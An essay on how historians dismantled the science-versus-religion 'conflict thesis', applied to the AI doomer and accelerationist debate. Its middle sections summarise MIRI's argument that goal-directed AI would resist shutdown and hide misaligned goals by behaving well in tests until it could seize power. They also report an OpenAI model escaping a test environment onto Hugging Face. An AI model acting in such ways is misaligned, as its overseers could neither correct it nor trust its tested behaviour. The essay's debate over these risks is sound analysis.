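The first battle White describes is over the shape of the earth. In his 1876 version, early Church Fathers are alarmed by the idea that the earth is round. Lactantius mocks it by asking whether anyone can believe in men whose feet are higher than their heads. In the sixth century Cosmas Indicopleustes, drawing on the Bible's description of the tabernacle, proposes a flat, oblong earth with walls at the edges to hold up the sky and angels to push the sun along. White calls this model a fortress and adds that the greatest minds in the Church worked to strengthen it. Theologians quote the Psalms against Columbus. White calls the whole conflict a "war of twelve centuries", with resistance lasting two hundred years after Magellan's expedition sailed around the world.

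In *Beyond War and Peace*, the historians of science Lindberg and Numbers (1987) rejected almost all of this account. They wrote that scarcely any Christian scholar of the Middle Ages denied that the earth was a sphere, and that these scholars knew its approximate circumference. From the early thirteenth century, medieval scholars had nearly all of Aristotle's works and took much of their picture of the universe from him. On this evidence, the learned men who questioned Columbus probably did not tell him that the earth was flat.

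White's own account shows that he ran together two questions, whether the earth is round and whether people live on its far side, then called the antipodes. He concedes that Augustine was inclined to accept a round earth. Augustine denied only that people lived at the antipodes, because Scripture mentions no such descendants of Adam. Boniface attacked Bishop Virgilius of Salzburg in the eighth century on the grounds that people at the antipodes would be beyond the reach of salvation. Tostatus, a theologian writing shortly before Columbus sailed, argued that Christ had sent the apostles to preach to every creature and they had never gone to the antipodes, so nobody could live there. The argument is bad, but it makes most sense coming from someone who already accepts that the earth is round. White counted all of these as battles in one war over the earth's shape.

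White's footnotes gave the story authority. Lindberg and Numbers complain that they dazzled even twentieth-century historians who should have known better. In *The Conflict of Science and Religion*, Colin Russell, another historian of science, traces one durable legend to a single, inadequately documented footnote in White. The legend is that clergymen denounced the Scottish doctor James Young Simpson for giving women chloroform in childbirth. Russell finds almost no evidence that they did. Any conflict over chloroform was between the medical establishments of London and Edinburgh, or between obstetricians and surgeons.

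### A quarrel among Protestants

Most historians who write about Draper and White do so to correct them. In *Relocating the Conflict between Science and Religion at the Foundations*, Ungureanu (2018) instead proposes reading them as evidence of what some Protestants of their time were arguing about. Liberal Protestants wanted a faith compatible with geology, Darwin and the historical study of the Bible. They separated religion, which they wanted to save, from theology, a word they used as an insult. The conflict they wrote about was between their own Christianity and the dogmatic kind, and they believed that religion would not conflict with science once it had dropped its dogma.

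Ungureanu traces this attitude back to the Cambridge Platonists, seventeenth-century theologians who wanted to rest Christianity on reason and disliked Catholics and Puritan enthusiasts about equally. Deists later took the criticisms that Protestants had first made of Rome and applied them to every established church. Draper and White came late to this tradition. In an 1863 book, Draper called Christianity "a gift of God" and the churches a human invention, open to criticism. By 1874 he worried that the old faith, as the churches taught it, was driving educated people out of religion altogether.

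The list of battles in Draper's preface supports this reading. Besides Galileo and the age of the earth, he included the rise of Islam, as a dispute over the nature of God, and the Reformation, as a dispute over whether the Church or the Bible decides what is true. Science was not a party to either dispute, so these choices seem to fit a Protestant's grievance against Rome better than a history of attacks on science.

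There are reasons to doubt at least part of Ungureanu's account. Draper wrote that it was "impossible that Religion and Science should accord", which is strange if he wanted to reconcile them. Lindberg and Numbers think White's distinction between religion and theology was mostly an afterthought, meant to set him apart from Draper. By one account, White intended to call his 1896 book a history of the warfare of science and *religion* until his collaborator George Lincoln Burr talked him out of it. But twenty years earlier White had already written that Christianity had often fostered science, so he probably held the belief before he settled on the wording. The physicist Tom McLeish raises a different objection in his review of *Science, Religion, and the Protestant Tradition*, where Ungureanu later developed the argument. He writes that Ungureanu explains what Draper and White hoped to achieve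 but not why two champions of evidence wrote such bad history, or whether they themselves believed that medieval people thought the earth was flat.

### How sceptics and historians took over the story

In an 1868 review of Draper, the Catholic writer Orestes Brownson predicted that Draper's attacks on Rome would lead readers to "pure materialism and atheism" rather than revive a purer Christianity. He was right about some readers. Mark Twain filled his copy of White with notes and concluded that the old theologians "never reasoned at all".

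Joseph McCabe, a former Catholic monk who wrote more than two hundred books, did the most to turn Draper's and White's books against religion as a whole. In 1927 he published *The Conflict Between Science and Religion* in a series of cheap pocket paperbacks for working people. He repeated much of what Draper and White had written but left out their hopes for religion. He directed much of his contempt at the liberals, who reinterpreted the old doctrines to suit modern knowledge and then announced that there had never been a conflict. He wrote that they lived in "the Land of Bunk". To McCabe, Christianity meant what the churches had always taught, so anyone who gave that up and still called himself a Christian was talking nonsense.

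Conservative believers had already made the same complaint about Draper and White. Ungureanu calls it a "remarkable twist of irony" that orthodox believers and militant unbelievers agreed, though they did not need to like each other or work together to do so. Both thought that religion depended on its traditional doctrines. Believers concluded that they should keep the doctrines and unbelievers that they should reject the religion, but both had to regard liberals as confused or dishonest. Draper had left moderates out of his history as a matter of method, and half a century later McCabe argued that they had no position at all.

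The story then reached the universities through George Sarton, a Belgian who did more than anyone to make the history of science an academic discipline. He founded its leading journal, *Isis*, and taught the subject at Harvard. He followed the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who held that humanity moves from a theological stage through a metaphysical one to a scientific one. In this view science replaces religion, and Sarton wrote that "most of the time a real warfare" had existed between them.

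Sarton also knew White and had a practical reason to be grateful to him. On Easter Sunday 1918, he wrote to White, a trustee of the Carnegie Institution, to ask for a recommendation there. Harvard could not renew his post, and he had a wife and daughter to support. He mentioned that both his Harvard courses had required him to cite White's "admirable" book repeatedly. The Carnegie Institution appointed him, whether or not through White's influence. In 1952 he was still listing Draper and White among the useful guides to the subject. Sarton once offered to publish a study by the sociologist Robert Merton and asked him to shorten its section on religion. Merton left the section as it was, and its account of how Puritanism helped the rise of science became the most celebrated part of the study.

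Ungureanu concludes that the real conflict thesis developed within the discipline that now condemns it. That is too generous to Draper, whose title alone did much to establish the idea of a conflict. But it does explain why historians had so much to undo, because the man who founded their profession had lent the story his authority.

### What historians put in its place

By 1960 L. Pearce Williams, one of Sarton's successors, was complaining of Sarton's "painfully naïve" division of the past into good guys and bad guys. In 1979 James Moore argued that the military language of Draper and White had constrained historians so much that even writers on the Christian response to Darwin went on describing battles, truces and surrenders. According to Lightman, most of the work since then has re-examined the famous episodes one at a time. Fewer historians have tried to replace the old account with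 another large one.

Lindberg and Numbers re-examined the conflicts White had described and repeatedly found that he had the sides wrong. The leading English geologists of the early nineteenth century, William Buckland, William Conybeare and Adam Sedgwick, were all clergymen. In disputes over the age of the earth and the extent of Noah's flood, professional geologists and biblical scholars stood together against amateurs in both subjects. The medieval Church's censorship had mixed effects. When theologians condemned propositions taken from Aristotle in 1270 and 1277, they closed off some lines of thought but also weakened his authority, and by the next century scholars were speculating freely about things he had ruled out, such as the rotation of the earth. Lindberg and Numbers wanted historians to ask how each side changed instead of who the aggressor was. They expected to find as much struggle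 within science and within Christianity as between them.

Even if many of the battles were imaginary, educated Victorians felt they were living through a war. Frank Turner, whose explanation Lindberg and Numbers summarise, thought the struggle was over jobs and authority. In Victorian Britain many men of science were clergymen, and the churches controlled much of education. A younger generation wanted science to be a profession that answered only to itself, so it set out to drive the clergy from research and end their control of teaching. The quarrel was partly between two generations of scientists, since the opponents of this change included older scientists, some of them laymen, who saw no reason to keep God out of their work, as well as churchmen who wanted to keep their control of teaching.

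Russell describes the tactics of the zoologist Thomas Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, and his friends. They delivered lay "sermons", ran secular Sunday schools, manoeuvred the men they wanted into important posts and lobbied successfully for Darwin's burial in Westminster Abbey. Russell also believes that they spread the conflict story deliberately, to raise the public standing of science. It is hard to prove that they were so calculating, but the story certainly suited them, and Huxley himself wrote that "extinguished theologians lie about the cradle of every science".

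The most famous battle took place at Oxford in 1860, where Huxley is supposed to have humiliated Bishop Samuel Wilberforce by saying he would rather have an ape for an ancestor than a man who misused his talents. Hardly anybody noticed the exchange at the time. A reporter for *The Athenaeum* left out the retort, and the botanist Joseph Hooker told Darwin that his own answer to the bishop, not Huxley's, had been the best. Wilberforce's objections were mostly scientific, and Darwin privately called the review on which he based them "uncommonly clever". The exchange came to be seen as a turning point only later, when the victorious Darwinians looked back on their struggle.

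John Hedley Brooke's *Science and Religion* (1991) did more than any other book to replace the conflict thesis. Brooke found that no single pattern, whether war, harmony or separation, fitted the whole record. Religious belief had sometimes supplied assumptions about nature, provided a motive or justification for studying it, or tipped the balance between rival theories. The same episode could involve conflict at one level and harmony at another. He was just as critical of Christian writers such as Stanley Jaki and Rodney Stark, who reversed the old story and credited Christianity with producing science. Ronald Numbers later named Brooke's view the complexity thesis. Lightman reports that Brooke himself does not think it is a thesis. He regards complexity as a guide for research, a reminder to study a period closely before deciding which model, if any, fits it.

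In *The Territories of Science and Religion* (2015), Peter Harrison argued that "science" and "religion" are modern Western categories, which historians then read back into centuries that did not divide up life that way. Both words began as names for inner qualities of a person, and only after the Reformation did they come to mean bodies of doctrine and knowledge. Until the nineteenth century, then, science and religion did not exist as two bodies that could be at war. In *The Modern Invention of "Science-and-Religion"* (2016), a reply to his reviewers, Harrison compared "religion" to jade. People use that name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which form in different ways, so no single account can explain how jade forms. He hopes that once readers see how the categories arose, the problem of how they relate will dissolve.

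He may hope for too much, since some people today believe for religious reasons that the earth is six thousand years old, and geologists contradict them. Historians also can't write about the Middle Ages without some modern words. But anyone who applies "science" and "religion" to a thousand years of history has to show what the words covered at each date, which Draper and White never did.

### Objections and replies

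Numbers, who named the complexity thesis, is also one of its sharper critics. In *Simplifying complexity* (2010), he agrees that Brooke was right but reports that Brooke left many readers "emotionally and intellectually unsatisfied", because complexity has "little to recommend it besides its truth". He and Lindberg had warned in 1987 that no accurate account would ever be as simple as White's, and that this would be a handicap with the public. Saying that events were complicated also doesn't explain them, since the same is true of nearly everything.

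Numbers responded by looking for mid-sized patterns that hold for a century or two. He proposed five for the nineteenth century, including the growing habit of explaining nature without God and the retreat of religion into private life. John Stenhouse, writing in Lightman's collection, tested them against the work of Christian missionaries around the world and found that most needed heavy qualification. In the same collection, Miguel de Asúa divides the history of Argentina into three periods. He finds harmony in the late colonial period, from 1750 to 1810, with science in the Jesuit missions serving religion. Science and religion clashed during the nineteenth century, when secular politicians took up evolution, and clashed less often after the First World War. This seems a good reply to the complaint, because de Asúa's scheme is nearly as easy to remember as White's and other historians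 could disprove it if it were wrong.

A second objection is that real conflicts happened, and Galileo's is the obvious one. In 1616 the Holy Office declared it heretical to hold that the earth moves around the sun. In 1633, after Galileo had defended the idea in print, the Inquisition made him recant and kept him under house arrest for the rest of his life. Lindberg and Numbers reply that everyone involved was a Christian who accepted the authority of the Bible. The Catholic Church, under pressure from Protestants, had tightened its rules on who could interpret Scripture, and Galileo had offered interpretations of his own. He also lacked proof, because a rival system in which the earth stood still fitted everything he had seen through his telescope, and his argument from the tides convinced few people. About two decades before the trial, Jesuit astronomers in Rome had confirmed his discoveries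 and honoured him for them.

This reply shows that the affair was not simply science against religion, but it does not rule out a conflict between them. A Church court forced an astronomer to renounce a true claim about astronomy, and Copernicus's book, as Harrison notes, stayed on the Church's list of forbidden works until 1758. Lindberg and Numbers do not deny that there was serious conflict, but they reject the claims that it ran between two fixed sides and that Galileo's case was typical. The conflict thesis needs both claims, and the evidence is against them.

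Some scholars still defend a conflict view, among them the historian Yves Gingras and the biologist Jerry Coyne. Coyne says he does not believe in a continuous war, but he argues that science and religion are incompatible because both claim to know things about the universe and only science has reliable methods. History for Atheists answers that this is a claim about knowledge, not history. Two ways of thinking can be incompatible without the people who hold them fighting, and many scientists have held both. Coyne's argument about faith could therefore be right even if his view of the past is wrong. For the same reason, the historians' work should not be used to defend religion, since a period of peace between science and religion would not show that faith is a good guide to truth.

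Coyne has also pointed to a 2024 statistical study by the economist Matías Cabello, who counted words in digitised books. Words such as "God" and "Christ" were most common between about 1520 and 1720, and scientific words rose afterwards. Cabello also measured the pace of science by how much Wikipedia has on scientists and discoverers. Coyne conceded that such figures show only a correlation, but thought Cabello was "onto something". History for Atheists replies that clergymen made up much of the reading public in the first centuries of printing, and that printers stayed in business by selling cheap religious pamphlets, so the counts may show only who was buying books. That is a reasonable answer on the word counts, but the essay mostly jeers at the Wikipedia measure.

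Coyne suspects that historians deny the conflict because it is popular, and "woke", to tell people that they can have both Jesus and Darwin. Historians attribute the conflict thesis to the interests of Huxley and White. Neither explanation settles whether the thesis is true. It lost credibility because its cases did not hold up when people checked them.

### Four questions for the AI debate

A search found no published work that compares this history with the AI debate in detail, so the comparison made here is an argument by analogy with no historian's authority behind it. It also has a serious weakness. Scholars can check the conflict thesis against documents because it is about the past, but much of the AI dispute concerns forecasts that have yet to prove true or false. If someone builds a superintelligence and it kills everybody, Yudkowsky will have been right, however badly journalists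 drew the camps. If AI turns out to be a technology like electricity, the people who expected that will have been right. Showing that the labels are poor cannot settle which will happen, any more than a better account of Galileo can settle whether there is a God. It also gives no reason to think that moderates are correct, since the liberal Protestants, who were wrong about their opponents' history, may have been wrong about theology too.

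There is also far less evidence about the AI debate. Historians of science and religion had letters, trial records and a century of hindsight, whereas most accounts of the AI debate come from people taking part in it or reporting on it week by week. The comparison is only between the stories told about the two disputes. It does not liken doomers or accelerationists to a church, as some of their critics do.

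Even so, any story about two camps could contain the mistakes that historians found in the older one, and those mistakes suggest four questions.

1. Who tells the two-camp story, and what do they gain? White had a university to defend, Huxley's friends had a profession to build, and Sarton needed a salary. Their interests help to explain why the story spread, but they do not show that any part of it was false. In the AI debate, too, the answer has to name particular people, because an investor and a newspaper editor can repeat the same story for different reasons.

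2. Do the people placed in a camp hold what its label says? Later readers took White for an enemy of religion, and Wilberforce went down as a man who had nothing but the Bible to set against Darwin. The way to find out is to compare the label with what the person actually wrote. A few misfits prove little, since any label has some. Amodei and LeCun, who both sit oddly in the 2026 press guides, matter only if there are many more like them.

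3. Do the categories stay the same over time? Harrison needed many centuries to show how "religion" had changed. "Doomer" went from a name for people sure of catastrophe to a name for the head of an AI company in about three years. When a word moves that fast, a claim that doomers are gaining or losing ground may only mean that speakers have begun to apply it to different people.

4. Do the extremes join in discrediting the middle? For this to be true of AI, it would not be enough that people at both ends disagree with those in between, which is what being in between means. They would have to attack them on the same ground, as McCabe and the orthodox both did when they insisted that a religion without its old doctrines was no religion. The middle can also disappear without any attack, if the people describing the debate decide, like Draper, that only the extremists matter.

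## Are the two camps opponents or two versions of one belief?

People disagree about whether the AI debate has two sides. On one account, doomers and accelerationists are opponents, because doomers want to forbid AI development that accelerationists think it is wrong even to delay. On the other, they share a faith in godlike machines and disagree only about whether the machines will destroy people or save them. Judging between these accounts requires looking first at what the leading figures on each side argue.

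### Why Yudkowsky and Soares would ban superintelligence

*The Problem*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, sets out the reasoning behind the book in five steps. It first argues that AI will not stop at the human level. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without seeing any human games and surpassed every human player in three days. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can give a system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas evolution could not enlarge the human brain much without widening the birth canal and making it harder to walk. AI systems that can do AI research could also speed up their own improvement. MIRI therefore expects any system that matches people at everything to overtake them soon afterwards.

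MIRI next considers systems with goals, meaning systems that keep acting to bring about a particular result even when something gets in the way, whether or not they have desires or feelings. The chess program Stockfish constantly changes its plans, but it keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does. Long, complicated tasks need the same persistence, so companies that want AI to do them will end up building systems that have it. Anyone who tries to switch off such a system or change its goal becomes an obstacle to its current goal. It could resist without a survival instinct, just as Stockfish defends its king without one.

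The argument depends most on the claim that the system's goals would be the wrong ones. Training rewards good behaviour, and a system can learn to behave well without acquiring the aim its trainers had in mind. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans only for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste once led them to nourishing food and now leads them to junk food. Tests might not reveal the fault, because a system too weak to seize power would do best by behaving well until it was strong enough, and by then it would be too late to correct it.

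A superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill people without hating them, just by putting the planet to some other use, as builders kill crabgrass when they clear a site. MIRI asks readers to picture, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, and so do about two hundred years of thinking in a week. It concedes that experiments would still take time, but expects such minds to find ways to need fewer. It also rejects the hope that a superintelligence would keep people around to trade with, noting that when cars replaced horses, people turned the surplus horses into glue.

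MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. They want a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. As a first step, they propose that governments create an "off switch" by tracking the hardware and confining advanced work to a few monitored sites, so that they could shut it down quickly.

The conclusion covers only methods like today's. MIRI thinks safe methods may exist in principle, though finding them could take generations. If superintelligence were a century away, the argument would be less urgent, but no stronger or weaker.

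A reviewer who agrees with about half of the book, and has argued with Yudkowsky about the other half for years, thinks it proves "a fair bit less than what it states". According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book defends three of its premises at length but barely defends two others that it also needs. The step from "training does not reliably produce the goals we want" to "the goals will be lethal" seems the easiest to challenge. MIRI compares an AI's possible goals to lottery tickets, nearly all of which lose. But developers do not draw tickets at random, and the dispute is largely about how much training improves the odds.

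### Why Andreessen thinks caution kills

In June 2023, four months before his manifesto, Andreessen published an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World" on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z. He says thousands of studies show that more intelligent people do better in almost every part of life, from health to bringing up children, and that human intelligence has lifted us out of "mud huts". He argues that AI will add to the supply of intelligence, so it should improve nearly everything that intelligence improves. He concludes that people have a moral obligation to develop AI.

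If AI saves lives, then delaying it lets people die. "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives," Andreessen wrote in the manifesto, and he called the deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder", a passage that both Fortune (2023) and 404 Media quoted. This is an extreme way to put a familiar thought, and someone who believed that officials were withholding a cure might say much the same.

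Andreessen's argument would fail if AI were as dangerous as MIRI says, so he tries to rule that out. He describes AI as mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and calls the idea that it might decide to kill everyone "a profound category error". He says AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". He asks what observation could prove the doomers wrong, and says he mostly gets no answer. He attributes their fear to the panic that has greeted new inventions since electric lighting, and to a Californian attraction to cults.

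He addresses the fear of unemployment separately, arguing that when machines make goods more cheaply, prices fall, people spend what they save on other things, and supplying those things creates new jobs. He thinks this would hold even if AI could do all human work, because prices would drop almost to nothing and demand would grow enormously. This is a standard argument about past machines, but it is less clear that it still works when the machines can also do the new jobs, and he answers that only by saying that the cycle would repeat.

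Andreessen uses the word "doomer" in this essay for people who fear extinction, people who fear hate speech and misinformation, and people who fear for their jobs. He also lists AI ethicists among those who are "paid to be doomers". By June, then, he had already combined these groups into the single enemy of his October manifesto. He also wrongly describes "AI alignment" as the newer term, taken up by people worried about social harms. Researchers worried about extinction were using it long before.

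Andreessen's point that AI is not alive does not answer MIRI, whose idea of a goal does not require life. The chess program Stockfish is not alive either, and it beats every human player. His objection that MIRI's prediction cannot be tested is stronger. MIRI says that nobody can tell in advance where the danger begins and that good behaviour in tests proves little, so few observations could count against its prediction. An untestable prediction may still be true, though, and Andreessen's claim that slowing AI will cause deaths has the same weakness, because nobody can count the people an unbuilt machine would have saved.

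### Why neither accepts a middle course

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, his article for TIME, Yudkowsky granted that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he did not sign the letter that proposed it. On the website of their book, If Anyone Builds It, he and Soares reject several moderate proposals. They argue that governments cannot wait and see, because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. They also argue that controls on chips are not enough without a ban on research, because further breakthroughs might make it impossible to stop people from building a superintelligence. MIRI does not consider oversight by America and a few allies sufficient, because it believes a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that if a careful company stops, careless ones will continue the work.

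Andreessen objects to moderate rules because he thinks they would not stay moderate. He accepts that every country bans some material, such as child pornography and incitement to violence, and that AI systems will have to respect such limits. But he says that once officials and activists have a means of restricting speech, they demand more and more restriction, and that the slippery slope "is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". He also expects companies to turn regulation to their advantage. He compares this to Prohibition in 1920s America, which sincere Baptists campaigned for and bootleggers made money from. He says the same happened after the 2008 financial crisis, when Congress set out to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" and those banks ended up much larger.

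Both men therefore think that a middle course cannot hold, but for different reasons, whereas McCabe and the orthodox attacked liberal Christianity on the same ground. Yudkowsky fears that modest rules would be too weak, and Andreessen fears that they would grow too strong. Andreessen also rejects the middle course more firmly. He treats moderates as cover for a cartel, while MIRI treats them as possible recruits, hoping that people who oppose a full ban will support the off switch as protection against smaller accidents.

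### Two sides of one coin

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, reject the whole debate in their book *The AI Con*. KQED, the San Francisco broadcaster, summarised their view as boosters and doomers being "flip sides of the same coin". Bender and Hanna think the term "AI" itself misleads people, and they want the public to question the story that AI's triumph is inevitable. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) repeats Bender's comment to the BBC that spring that the companies' alarms are part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* gives Altman, who has said that the bad outcome would be "lights out for all of us", as its first example of what it calls "AI Panic Marketing".

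Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, had described the general pattern in 2021, before ChatGPT, and called it "criti-hype". Critics accept an industry's boasts but treat them as cause for dread instead of hope, and so advertise the product they mean to attack. His targets included critics of social media who believed the platforms' own claims about how well they could manipulate people. The charge therefore extends beyond doomers. Someone who warns that a biased algorithm can read everyone's character from their face may also be helping the vendor, if the algorithm can't do that.

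The science writer Philip Ball gives the fullest recent version of this argument in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, written after Coxon's resignation and the alarm that followed. He says the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. In his account, Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people cannot understand, and the inventors now seem to believe it themselves. Ball thinks the warnings flatter them as much as the promises do, because both imply that only a genius could build something so powerful. He finds the difference between the industry's boosters and doomers less clear than people suppose.

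Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Coxon was truly worried and that Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who put the risk of extinction within a decade at 10% or more, spoke in good faith. But Ball thinks the figure has no basis, and he complains that no journalist asked how Hubinger arrived at it. The complaint is fair, because the public learns little from an industry insider's probability, including Huang's 0%, unless it comes with reasons.

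Ball's strongest example is an incident at OpenAI. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to an OpenAI model that had got out of a sealed test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. News reports said that the model had "gone rogue". Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, blamed the engineers. They had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and they could have shut it down at any time if they had been paying attention. Ball is right that words such as "rogue" take the blame off the company. But Mitchell's facts do not refute the doomers, because MIRI also accuses the laboratories of lax security and expects AI systems to find unintended ways past obstacles, as this model did.

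### The family tree

Some critics who say the two camps share a belief also trace its history. Farrell, who teaches international affairs at Johns Hopkins University, does so in *The Singularity is Nigh!*, an essay first published by The Economist in 2023. He traces both camps to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that people would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that ordinary human history would then end in a "Singularity". Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, took up this idea as a promise of immortality, while Yudkowsky treated it as a danger to avert. Farrell calls the result a schism between two sects and thinks it has pushed practical questions aside.

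In 2023, Gebru and Torres proposed the acronym TESCREAL for seven related movements that they believe are driving the race to build AGI. The first four are transhumanism, the hope of escaping the limits of the body and mind through technology; extropianism, a 1990s community that discussed uploading minds to computers; singularitarianism, which welcomes the singularity; and cosmism, which imagines people merging with their machines. The others are rationalism, the movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong; effective altruism; and longtermism, which makes improving the distant future a moral priority. Religion News Service reports that Torres left an evangelical upbringing, found in transhumanism something to fill "a religion-shaped hole", and wrote alongside some of its best-known figures before turning against it. Torres compares the doomers and accelerationists to relatives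 who quarrel viciously but "share most everything else", including the hope of settling the universe. On this view, they disagree mainly about whether the world is ready for AGI yet.

The two camps share a history. In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote that the singularity was a good thing and that people should help bring it about. Altman has credited him with getting many people interested in AGI and with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Many of Anthropic's founders had ties to effective altruism, and they started the company with money from backers in that movement. Yudkowsky, the leading opponent of superintelligence, therefore helped inspire the companies that are trying to build it.

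But Yudkowsky's history also shows how much views can change within one intellectual tradition. He wanted to hasten the singularity in 2000 and now wants to outlaw it, which is hard to call a dispute about timing. Seth Lazar, a philosopher of machine intelligence, says that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and leaves out other strands in the history of AI. The obvious omissions are Hinton and Bengio, who made their names in neural networks and raised the alarm about extinction late in their careers. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, objects to being grouped with Andreessen, who on Brennan's reading expects AI to change the world roughly as the internet did. Many AI safety advocates expect something that could kill everyone or else build a Dyson sphere, a structure around the sun to collect its energy. Brennan still sees some kinship between the two groups, comparing them to Lutherans,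 who most hate "a different kind of Lutheran".

The critics do not agree with one another about the machines either. Bender thinks the claims about their power are unsubstantiated. Torres thinks AI would sideline and eliminate the human species even in the best outcome of the race for AGI, and so is closer to Yudkowsky than to Bender on the danger. Part of the difference is about words, since Brennan would count a person whose mind had been transferred to a machine as a survivor and Torres, it seems, would not.

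### Will AI transform society at all?

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) draw the main division between people who expect AGI to transform society and people who doubt that it will. They point out that this question comes before the question of whether AGI will help or harm society. They call those who expect the transformation "transformationalists", whether they dread the change or long for it. The "skeptics" who doubt it have little else in common. Some transformationalists, such as Kurzweil, treat the transformation as certain, while Bostrom and others call it likely. Some skeptics make their own long-range forecasts and reach a different answer, and others distrust such forecasting altogether. The economist Daron Acemoglu refused to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead.

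According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in this dispute relies on answers to three questions, often without saying so. Can there be intelligence that is not biological, and would people recognise it? How far back and how far ahead can a forecast sensibly reach? Will innovation speed up, hold steady or slow down? For the last question, they let B be the growth of bottlenecks, the problems that hold up further progress, and I the growth of innovations that overcome them.

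- If I > B, each invention makes the next one easier, and the result is a singularity.
- If I = B, progress continues at a steady rate.
- If B > I, new ideas become ever harder to find, and progress stagnates.

Kurzweil's forecast assumes that I > B will hold indefinitely. On the sceptics' side, Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study estimating that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the same discovery takes ever more effort. AI that can do research might reverse this trend, as MIRI expects, but economists cannot tell from past figures whether it will.

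Neither side has a good record of long-range prediction. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams forecast that the rate of technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's most persistent critic, holds that all growth eventually levels off in an S-shaped curve. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and predicted that it would settle at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it is now about 92%. Fisher and Severini conclude that science cannot settle these questions and that philosophers and historians should have more of a say in the debate. They are right about the philosophers and historians but may be too quick to give up on evidence. We know Modis's prediction failed because people counted internet users, and each year of AI progress shows a little more about which forecasts are going wrong.

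Fisher and Severini's most useful point is that if enough powerful people believe AGI is inevitable, they may make it so. Vinge similarly argued that anyone who thinks superintelligence is possible has a strong reason to be the first to build it. The point applies well to executives such as Altman, who has described the coming progress as "unstoppable", but badly to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose whole campaign assumes that governments can decide not to build superintelligence. Doomers of this kind don't believe the outcome is inevitable, whatever else they share with boosters.

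### The charge of secular religion

Writers in this dispute often call one another religious. Andreessen compared the AI risk movement to millenarian cults, which expect a total transformation of the world that only the faithful will survive. Farrell in turn called Andreessen's manifesto a Nicene creed because it uses the words "we believe" 113 times. Other writers point to "Roko's basilisk", an idea posted on LessWrong that a future superintelligence might torture anyone who had failed to help create it. New Lines Magazine recounts that Yudkowsky deleted the post and rebuked the person who wrote it, adding that the idea had given several forum members nightmares and nervous breakdowns.

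Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds the same six stages in religious prophecies and in the AI story: the world is fallen, a prophet speaks, a time of trials follows, humanity comes close to destruction, a saviour intervenes and paradise begins. In the AI version, the saviour is the researcher who solves alignment. He also notes that Wikipedia lists more than 200 failed predictions of the end of the world. He concludes that policymakers should give warnings about AI less weight and treat them as an expression of ancient anxieties.

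The pattern fits because Thelot combines the promise of escape from the body, which comes from optimists such as Kurzweil, with the risk of extinction, which comes from the pessimists. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a disaster with no paradise after it. The list of failed predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one. It is still a good reason to ask anyone who predicts doom for arguments, but MIRI has given some, and Thelot does not answer them.

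Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, knows the religious background better and draws the opposite conclusion. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, he finds old Christian patterns in both camps. He traces them to the idea that history is the perfecting of mind and that perfection may mean the end of humanity. The Greek words for "perfect" and "end" are closely related. In the fourth century, Gregory of Nyssa warned against reaching perfection too quickly. The medieval Brethren of the Free Spirit thought they could become divine by casting off moral restraint, and Moynihan calls them the spiritual accelerationists of their day. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest, believed that technological civilisation was building a planetary mind that would leave the old humanity behind.

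People worried about AI safety also have medieval precursors. Theologians such as William of Ockham believed that God had unlimited power and that no human idea of reason could bind Him. They distinguished what God had ordained from everything He could do. Moynihan compares this to the distinction between an aligned superintelligence and an unaligned one. He also sees the Christian hope of a thousand years of peace in some safety advocates' expectation that an aligned superintelligence would settle every question for good.

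Moynihan then asks what such a pedigree proves, and turns to a dispute between two German philosophers. In 1949 Karl Löwith claimed that the modern belief in progress was only the Christian story of salvation in disguise, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people developed the idea of progress because the expected end of the world never came, which gave them time to notice that their discoveries were adding up. In his account, the idea then filled a place Christianity had left empty, and people expected too much of it, such as an ultimate purpose for history. He blamed Christianity for these excessive demands and did not think they discredited the idea itself.

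Moynihan thinks this may be happening to the idea of existential risk. He insists that extinction is different from apocalypse, since an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, while extinction "heralds only the ending of sense" and leaves nobody to care. So he takes the danger from AI seriously but distrusts the dream of a permanent solution. He is not a neutral judge, since he is a visiting researcher at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. But he applies the warning to himself, admitting that he probably expected too much of the idea at the end of his own book on human extinction.

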